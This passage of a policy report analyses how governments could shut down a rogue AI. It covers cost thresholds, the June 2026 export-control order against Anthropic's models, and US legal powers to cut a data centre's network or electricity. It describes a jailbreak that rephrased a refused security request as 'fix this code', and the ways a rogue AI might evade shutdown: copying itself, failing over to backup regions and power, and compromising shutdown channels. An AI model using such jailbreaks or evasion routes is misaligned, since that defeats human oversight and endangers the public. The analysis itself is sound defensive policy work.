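A simple calculation can show when a drastic measure is worth taking. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss it would cause if nobody acted, *e* the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and *C* the harm the measure itself would do, even if the alarm is false.

If defenders do nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If they act, they pay *C* and still expect to lose the part that the measure fails to avert, which is *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Acting is better when

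*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing by *e* × *L* gives the lowest probability at which acting pays: *p* must exceed *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose a measure costs $5 billion, about as much as the CrowdStrike failure, and would avert half of a $100 billion loss. The threshold is 5 / (0.5 × 100), or 10%. Defenders should act if they think there is more than a 10% chance that the threat is real, even if they think it probably isn't.

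A less effective measure needs much stronger evidence. If it averted only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 50%. If it averted a twentieth, the threshold would reach 100%, and a measure that averted less than that would not be worth taking even if the threat were certain. The table applies the rule to the rough costs above, with *L* held at $100 billion.

| Measure | Cost | Threshold if it averts half the loss | Threshold if it averts a tenth |
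|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a large cloud region for a day | $1.5 billion | 3% | 15% |
| Disruption on the scale of CrowdStrike | $5 billion | 10% | 50% |
| Switching off the US internet for five days | $40 billion | 80% | Never worth it |

Doubts about effectiveness therefore seriously weaken the case for Vermeer's global options. These options would do enormous harm, and *e* would be small if the AI could route around a shutdown. The value of *e* could even be negative if a measure helped the AI, and then no probability, however high, would justify it. Vermeer warns that an AI with shielded robots or backed-up systems might recover from a pulse while people had lost the computers and electricity they needed to fight it.

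The rule compares a drastic measure with doing nothing, but defenders usually have a cheaper, narrower option that it should also be compared with. Suppose that cancelling the AI's accounts would cost $50 million and avert 40% of the $100 billion loss, while the $5 billion measure would avert 50%. The extra $4.95 billion would avert only another 10% of the loss, or $10 billion if the threat is real. That extra cost is justified only if *p* is above about 50%, rather than the 10% the rule gives.

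Gruetzemacher's simpler test is that the damage that triggers a class of measures should be of roughly the same order as the damage the measures would do. This matches the break-even rule only when the threat is nearly certain and the measure nearly perfect. Under that rule, if *p* and *e* were both one half, the threatened damage would have to be more than four times the damage from the measures to justify them. Gruetzemacher does require extremely confident verification before anyone shuts down power or production on a large scale, which keeps *p* high in those cases, but accepts that reaching that confidence may take time.

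Another problem with waiting until an incident has done a certain amount of damage is that countermeasures cannot avert harm that has already happened, so that harm should count only as evidence of what is coming. An AI that was quietly copying itself might have done very little damage at the point when it could have been stopped with the least disruption.

### What the rule leaves out

The estimates of outage costs count company losses, insurance claims or economic output, but not deaths. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At $10 million per death, 500 deaths from a shutdown would add $5 billion to *C* and raise the threshold in the main example from 10% to 20%. Many people would object to putting a price on these deaths at all, particularly because the defenders would have chosen to endanger bystanders. The rule treats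 a death that defenders cause the same as one they fail to prevent.

Irreversible harm creates the opposite difficulty, because the rule can then justify drastic measures at very low probabilities. Suppose the AI might end civilisation and someone puts that loss at $100 trillion, which is surely too low. A $5 billion measure that averted half of it would be worth taking at a probability of one in 10,000. An official who followed the rule might then shut down a cloud region after almost any alarm that mentioned extinction. Estimates of such small probabilities are mostly guesswork, and repeated false alarms would do harm that a single calculation misses, because the public would soon stop cooperating. I don't think this means officials should ignore very large losses, but the rule offers little help when a guess about *L* decides the answer.

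The rule also adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of how they are distributed. Suppose a data-centre operator would pay $1 billion of the cost of a shutdown and would suffer only $2 billion of the $100 billion loss. Even if the threat were certain, a shutdown that averted half the loss would save the operator only $1 billion. The operator would therefore have no financial reason to volunteer, although society as a whole would gain a great deal.

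Customers would have trouble recovering their share of the losses. Coyer and Alafriz (2025) found in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* that contracts and insurance gave companies little relief during widespread outages, and that smaller firms had little power to negotiate better terms. Howard's account of the Microsoft outage suggests that a deliberate shutdown could leave customers worse off than an accidental outage. Insurance covers an outside provider's outage only if the policy extends to non-malicious system failure, and an insurer could argue that a shutdown on government orders is not a failure. A promise of public compensation would give operators and customers less reason to resist a shutdown, though it would not reduce the total harm.

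Finally, the rule assumes that defenders must decide now, and so ignores the value of waiting for better information.

### Would preparation make officials readier to act?

Gruetzemacher proposes reducing the harm in advance. Governments would store food and medicine, add spare capacity to the power system, and plan how to keep governing during a long shutdown. Officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew that people could get through it. In the main example, halving *C* to $2.5 billion would lower the threshold from 10% to 5%. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI that was still deciding whether to rebel.

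Preparation reduces the harm from ordinary failures. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) notes that applications designed to run across several sites or regions can keep working when one of them fails. But these designs depend on only a little failing at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drone strikes disabled two of the three sites in AWS's Emirati region at once, so standard recovery plans failed. A broad measure against a rogue AI would probably make them fail too.

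Legal rules can also hinder backups. According to IncidentHub's *H1 2026 Cloud SaaS Reliability Report*, some services from the software company Salesforce must keep data in particular places, and the company needed almost four weeks to move users' data from the damaged region to Sweden. A government that wanted customers to be able to leave a region quickly would have to decide in advance where their data could go.

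A more serious problem is that digital backups can also help the AI. If a customer's software automatically restarts in another region when its own region goes offline, an agent running on that customer's account may restart there too. Backup generators keep every machine in the building running, including the AI's. Such preparation lowers *e* along with *C*, and if both fell by half, the threshold would not change.

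Supplies that don't depend on computers avoid this problem. Stored food, paper records and a hospital's own generator help people through a shutdown without giving the AI anywhere to run. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but says no state has acted on their findings. Households may not be ready either. The News International's *What happens if the internet goes down for good?* (2026) cites a 2024 US government survey in which 83% of respondents had taken at least three steps to prepare for a disaster, but only 32% felt confident that those steps would help them survive one.

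The cost of preparing is easier to justify because most of the benefit would come from emergencies unrelated to AI. If preparation saved $2.5 billion in a rogue-AI shutdown, and such a shutdown had a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected saving would be only $50 million a year. But the same supplies and backup plans would help in storms, cyberattacks and cloud failures, which happen every year.

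It is less certain that officials would become more willing to act. The 313 deliberate shutdowns of 2025 suggest that some governments will cause serious harm without much preparation when other people bear it. An elected official who expects the blame for a false alarm might still hesitate after *C* had fallen by half. The claim could be tested fairly easily. RAND has already run its exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents four times, and it could run it again, telling some players that hospitals and food suppliers were ready for a shutdown and others that they were not.

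## Can the US government order a company to switch off a model?

The US government has forced leading AI models offline once, in June 2026. It used export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries and gives the government no general power to shut down a model. Officials were worried that people would misuse the models through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Although they were not responding to a rogue AI, the case is still the best evidence of how quickly a shutdown order can work and how well it might survive in court.

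### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

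Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June. Accounts of the next day differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration talked with Anthropic for hours early on Friday but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, and would describe the danger only as a "national security threat".

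Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

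Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the model could not stay available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

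The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

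Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. The order therefore gave officials bargaining power over matters that had little to do with exports.

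### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

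Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that withdrawing a model over such a narrow jailbreak would halt essentially all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. When the company later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of exploiting a flaw.

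Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, agreed with the company. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws, along with code containing planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the fixes into scripts that tested them.

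The public evidence favours Anthropic, although the company chose the outside expert and the government has not released its own analysis. A harmless demonstration can still expose a serious weakness if the same technique would unlock more dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz suggests testing this by using the technique on real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot.

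### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require licences for exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Act permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it restrict an item that might be diverted to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

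Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment of ordinary rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Commerce had never used one so broadly. The underlying rule concerns Chinese and Russian military intelligence, which makes it a strange basis for cutting off ordinary foreign users, such as an office worker in Canada.

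The interim-controls provision has its own procedural problem. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be true of the letters in general, but it doesn't settle what this provision required.

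The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who gives a foreign colleague a file of controlled model weights has probably made a deemed export. But an ordinary user of Fable 5 sends prompts to Anthropic's servers and gets back answers, without ever receiving the weights.

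Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange probably releases nothing. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and its regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule. Commerce also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export control, a bill that would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power.

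Commerce could reply that access slowly releases the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the regulations still don't treat sharing object code as a deemed export.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers a better argument for the government, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyberattack tool, for example, might be information necessary to develop a controlled item. This argument could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. The letter restricted the models as a whole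 and did not name the controlled items.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock seems closer to right about ordinary users, but the government has a much stronger case for controlling the weights.

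### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, brought the first legal challenge to the order on 23 June in federal court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes. Legion told the court that losing the model was making its business less viable.

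Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs the president had imposed under emergency powers.

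Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped its case after the models became available again, so the court never decided whether using a hosted model is an export. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a company can mainly argue that the order is unconstitutional or that officials acted entirely outside the statute. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic would probably win if a judge reached those questions, but that suing would mostly end the chance of a political settlement.

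A company that ignored the letter would risk heavy fines, and its executives could face up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Most companies would comply first and challenge the order later, even if they expected to win. In an emergency this would help defenders, because a legally doubtful order could stop the AI long before a court ruled on it.

### Other emergency statutes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. It covers services more clearly than export-control law does, and the Treasury has used it to ban supplying certain cloud services to Russia. However, IEEPA's Berman Amendment protects the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion argued that Fable and its answers qualify, and the Harvard Law Review essay finds this at least arguable.

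IEEPA would also be hard to use against many rogue AIs. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. An American company's AI running on American servers would not obviously qualify. The government would have a better case if foreign hackers had stolen the weights, or if escaped copies were attacking from servers overseas.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has no such foreign requirement. It allows the president to make companies put defence orders ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Act is mainly meant to get things made, so using it to switch something off would be novel. Officials might try to allocate the company's chips to other work, leaving the model with nothing to run on. But the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian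 market only after finding, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to national defence.

The Act would be more useful for getting help from companies. The government could require a cloud company to give defenders priority for computing power, or a security firm to put the defenders' work first. The Act also protects companies from liability for damages that result from obeying an order, which might reassure a cloud provider worried about lawsuits from its other customers.

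### Constitutional limits

If no statute fits, the president would have to rely on his or her own constitutional powers. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) makes this difficult. During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have largely adopted, that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's will. Where Congress has been silent, whether the president can act depends more on the circumstances.

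A court would therefore care a great deal about whether export-control law covers hosted models. Five years before *Youngstown*, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants. The pending Remote Access Security Act is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants, since one chamber has voted to grant the power and the other hasn't yet refused it. Judges might also give a president more latitude against an AI that was attacking hospitals than in a labour dispute, although Truman lost despite citing the Korean War.

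The Court ruled about eight weeks after Truman's order, whereas Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks. If an emergency shutdown lasted no longer than that, *Youngstown* might do more to discourage future presidents than to stop the one who gave the order.

Due process is less of an obstacle to acting quickly. The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes someone's property, but courts allow officials to act first in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food and hear the owner's objections afterwards. By the same reasoning, a 90-minute deadline could be constitutional if the danger were urgent enough. The government would find it harder to defend withholding its reasons or giving the company no fair way to contest them later.

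Free speech could matter more, particularly for published models. Courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights. An order to stop an AI from breaking into computers should be easier to defend, because its purpose would be unrelated to the ideas anyone was expressing.

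Officials also may not use a security power to punish a critic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the label was unlawful. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that Lin found the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Lin called the government's supporting record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

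The ruling did not concern the June order, and a related case was still before an appeals court at the time. But the ruling shows that judges will examine the evidence behind a national security claim. A company that the government has recently retaliated against unlawfully may also not believe the government's next urgent warning, even if it is genuine.

### Would the same order stop a rogue AI?

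An order like this could work within hours if the rogue AI ran only on the developer's servers and the developer cooperated. But Anthropic went further than the letter required. Export controls restrict who may have access to a model and do not forbid anyone to run it. If Anthropic could have identified its foreign users, it could have kept serving Americans. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect nationality data, so an identical letter might not take the model offline again.

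The order might do nothing to stop an AI that went rogue inside its developer's own laboratory, because American employees could lawfully keep it running. The order would also exclude foreign employees, which Rozenshtein points out could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's foreign staff had to wait two weeks for an exemption.

The order also cut off people who posed no apparent threat. Allied governments lost access to Mythos 5, as did organisations that had been using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. According to a report that Mowshowitz quotes, Britain's prime minister asked the US government to exempt British users, and it refused. The measure was far broader than concern about foreign military intelligence would justify.

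The government has not published a standard for when it will do this again. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework under which developers can share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the framework in early August but did not make it public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, found that it was still unpublished in October. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't take part in the framework.

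Rasser would replace this with a statutory agency that could match the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while an acute threat would lead to an emergency order, with written findings within 30 days and court review. The proposed emergency review would take 72 hours, which is reasonable for a disputed jailbreak but slow for an AI that is copying itself. In June the government went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide withdrawal in little more than a day. A law for rogue AI would probably have to let officials issue a short-term order first and review it afterwards. Congress is considering a dedicated shutdown power.

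Even a well-drafted order to the developer would not reach copies running elsewhere. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes the same limit for published weights. If a rogue AI sent its weights to a foreign server, this would be an export, but the AI would be unlikely to apply for the required licence. Officials would have to turn to whoever owned the machines, or to the companies that supplied their network connections and power.

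## Can officials cut a data centre's network or electricity?

If a company cannot or will not stop a rogue AI, officials might try to cut the network or electricity to the data centre where it is running. US law gives them some emergency powers over communications and electricity, but Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind.

Officials lack some of the powers they would want. Others arguably exist, but nobody has used them in this way and no court has ruled on whether they apply. An untested power can still be useful in an emergency, as the June order against Anthropic showed. An official with no statute to cite would find it harder to persuade a power company to cut off a paying customer.

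### The president's power to close networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, titled *War powers of President* in the U.S. Code, gives the president the broadest power over networks. To close a radio station, the president must proclaim that there is a war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, and judge the closure necessary for national security or defence. To close a "facility or station for wire communication", the president must proclaim that there is a state or threat of war involving the United States. In either case, the president may instead put a government department in control of the equipment, with compensation for the owners.

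Data centres connect to the internet mainly through fibre-optic cables, which would probably count as wire, so the stricter condition would apply to them. The looser condition could help officials shut down a site's satellite or mobile links.

A rogue AI on American servers would not obviously amount to a threat of war, even if it was attacking hospitals. But the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency", as JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out, and judges are usually reluctant to overrule a president on such questions. An AI that disguised its attacks as a foreign government's might make the proclamation easier to justify.

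Whether the power covers the internet is disputed. Congress extended it to wire communications in 1942, when these were telephone calls and telegrams. Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* reports that Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), acknowledged that no president had directly applied section 706 to the internet but thought that it could apply. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat to shut down the* also interprets "wire communications" as including internet networks.

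The Act's definition supports this reading. It covers the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection, along with the equipment and services incidental to that transmission.

Opderbeck (2013), in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, connects the question to net neutrality, the policy that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. If the FCC had jurisdiction over the internet to enforce net neutrality, the president might have emergency powers over it too. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's net neutrality rules, holding that broadband is an "information service" that the agency cannot regulate like a telephone company. The ruling weakens the connection but doesn't settle whether the president has those powers, because an information service can still travel over wires.

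Even on the broad reading, section 706 applies more clearly to a data centre's cables and routers than to its servers. A server running an AI model mainly does computing, and the government would have to argue that this computing is incidental to communication. The president would have a stronger legal case for ordering carriers to disconnect the building than for ordering its owner to switch off the computers.

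Section 706 derives from a 1912 radio law, which President Wilson used during the First World War to put radio stations under the Navy. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes the section as little used and largely forgotten, so its history offers little guidance. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* lists it among the powers in the secret Presidential Emergency Action Documents, which officials have prepared for extreme circumstances, so the government may still have plans for it. If those plans include a draft order, a president could act quickly.

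Some members of Congress have worried more about abuse of shutdown powers than about delay. Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a 2020 House bill that never became law, would have limited shutdowns to 48 hours unless Congress agreed to extend them. It would also have made the government compensate providers and their customers. Compensation could make carriers more willing to obey, but 48 hours might be too short to search for hidden copies of the AI.

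### Wireless shutdowns and the 2010 bill

The US government has a procedure for shutting down mobile networks, called Standard Operating Procedure 303. It dates from 2006. The year before, after the London bombings, US authorities had cut mobile service in several New York tunnels because they feared that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb.

Under the procedure, a state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security requests a shutdown. A federal coordinating centre then asks questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers in the area. It uses a similar process to restore service. A shutdown can cover a single tunnel or an entire city.

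Most of the details are secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for the full text, but in 2015 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that releasing it could endanger people. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how quickly the procedure works or what legal authority the government would rely on if a carrier refused.

Procedure 303 would do little against an AI in a data centre with fibre connections. It is more useful as a model, because it settles in advance who may request a shutdown, who checks that the request is genuine and who calls the carriers. Defenders trying to disconnect a data centre would have to settle these questions during the emergency.

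In 2010 three senators, Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper, proposed a bill that came closer to what defenders would need. It would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and order the operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures, for 30 days at a time. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible. Critics said the bill would create an "internet kill switch", a legal power to order a shutdown. A committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2011 the sponsors proposed a version that expressly denied officials any authority to shut down the internet, but it also failed.

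The bill's supporters argued that the president already had a more drastic power. *The US government couldn't shut down the internet, right?* quotes a 2010 Senate committee report which concluded that under section 706 the president could take over wire communications and "shut a network down". Supporters of a new law had a reason to describe the old one as alarmingly broad, so the report is weak evidence of what a court would decide. But if they were right, defeating the bill left in place a blunter power than the bill would have granted.

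### One building, many carriers

Disconnecting a data centre is legally and practically awkward because no single company controls its connection to the internet. Operators buy service from several carriers, whose cables enter the building at different points, so that one broken cable will not take the site offline. A large colocation site may host dozens of carriers, and its tenants can each buy their own connections. Some tenants also have private lines to other buildings, which do not use the public internet.

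A cooperative operator could unplug all of these connections from inside. Without the operator, officials would first need a complete list of the carriers, and the operator is the company most likely to have one. They would then have to contact each carrier, prove that the request was genuine and persuade its lawyers. Many carriers' contracts let them suspend a customer who is attacking others, but the customer may be the colocation operator or an innocent tenant.

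Suppose a site had eight connections and officials had an independent 95% chance of cutting each one in time. Their chance of cutting all eight would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

Section 706 could in theory bind every carrier at once, but only after a proclamation about war. In a lesser emergency, officials seem to lack the power to order all of a site's carriers to disconnect it, although they can ask for help or go to court.

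### What electricity law covers

Cutting a data centre's electricity seems simpler than cutting its network, since a building usually has far fewer electricity suppliers than internet connections. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut power in a middle-range case, such as their example of the agent on leased machines. They find five problems that could undermine an order to do so, including the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

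Heatmap News explains that electricity law wasn't designed for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a world in which something happening autonomously inside one could harm people thousands of miles away.

The Energy Secretary's best-known emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, does not mention disconnecting a customer. It applies during a war or an emergency arising from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The Secretary can act quickly, without notice or a hearing, but the text in the U.S. Code authorises orders for temporary connections and for the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. The Energy Department's regulation, in the eCFR, likewise describes a power to order connection, generation or delivery.

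A recent ruling makes it much harder to argue that the Department of Energy's power to direct electricity deliveries includes a power to direct them away from someone. In 2025 the department used section 202(c) to stop a Michigan coal plant from closing on schedule, and Michigan sued. The D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) limited the power to cases where inadequate electricity supply risks substantial harm and the department in particular must act immediately. The judges treated the power as a last resort for when states, their utilities and regional grid organisations are unable or unwilling to respond.

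The decision was unanimous (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). A coalition led by West Virginia asked the full court to revisit it (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court has since rejected the department's own attempt to overturn it (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

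Section 202(c) does not give officials the power to disconnect a data centre because it hosts a rogue AI if there is no electricity shortage.

A more promising part of the Federal Power Act is Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015. It applies when the president declares a "grid security emergency", such as a malicious electronic attack that threatens equipment essential to the grid. The Energy Secretary can then order emergency measures to protect or restore the grid, for up to 15 days at a time. If a rogue AI were attacking power stations, the Secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect the data centre it was attacking from.

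No Secretary has tried this. A court would have to decide whether software can commit a "malicious act" and whether the Secretary's authority covers the data centre's electricity supply. The power would also not apply to an AI that attacked only banks and hospitals, so a capable AI could avoid triggering it by leaving the grid alone.

### What utilities and states may do

Utilities routinely disconnect customers under rules that state regulators approve. They can typically cut off a customer who doesn't pay, after giving notice, and can act immediately if faulty wiring or equipment endangers people or the network. Neither ground applies to a customer that pays its bills and draws electricity safely, even if its computers are attacking a distant hospital. Some utilities also reserve the right to disconnect a customer when a public authority orders it.

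A utility that deliberately disconnected a data centre when its rules did not allow it might face claims from the data centre and its tenants, and questions from its regulator. Its usual protection against liability for interruptions might not apply. The utility would also have no expertise in judging whether an AI had escaped control.

Utilities and grid operators have wider powers during electricity shortages, when they can cut some customers' supply to prevent a general blackout. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to accept disconnection in such an emergency. Texas will therefore have the technical means to disconnect some large data centres, but no legal power to use it against a rogue AI.

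Other regions are still arguing about who should lose power even in a shortage. PJM, which runs the grid from Virginia to Illinois, said it would cut off data centres of 50 megawatts or more during shortages from June 2027, usually with 30 minutes' to a few days' warning (ZURB, *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*). In October 2026, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden in shortages (Kyrylenko 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*). Trabish's *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (2026) found that utilities and data-centre companies still had no common operating guidelines for flexible service.

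A utility could adapt these arrangements by writing into its contract with a new data centre that it may disconnect the site when a named public authority certifies a loss of control. Because the customer would have agreed in advance, the utility would face much less legal risk. But existing sites have no reason to accept such a clause, and a smaller site might never need a special contract.

Emergency laws in some states let a governor who has declared a disaster take over private property or control the distribution of essential goods. A governor might stretch these powers to cover a data centre's electricity, but the laws were mostly written for storms, fuel shortages and riots. This use is also untested, and the powers would vary from state to state.

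### Finding the machines and draining the backup

Even when an order would clearly be lawful, officials need to know where the AI is running. Victims of an intrusion can see which network addresses the attacks came from, but an agent can route its traffic through computers it has hijacked elsewhere, and tracing it may require records from several companies. Officials would not need to find the exact rack, because a utility can usually cut off a building or a large part of one. But if they picked the wrong building, they would take a whole building of innocent customers offline and leave the AI running.

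The order must also reach the people who carry it out. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the IT systems used to send a shutdown order. Control-room staff would have good reason to doubt an unusual message telling them to disconnect a major customer, particularly during a cyberattack. They would want to confirm it by telephone or in person, which would delay the shutdown.

When the grid supply stops, batteries power the data centre for the few minutes that its diesel generators need to start. Large sites often store enough fuel for a day or more and have contracts for further deliveries.

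Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases in which backup power worked as intended, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid's reliability, has described a similar one. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused brief drops in voltage, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched themselves to backup power within a minute and a half, without being ordered to. The sudden loss of so much demand worried the grid's managers, but the computers kept running.

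Backup systems do sometimes fail, as Google's did in London in October 2026. Defenders might get lucky, but they couldn't plan on it.

Some data centres hardly need the grid. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering the expansion of one of the largest AI sites. To stop such a site, officials would have to cut off its gas as well, which involves a different supplier and different laws.

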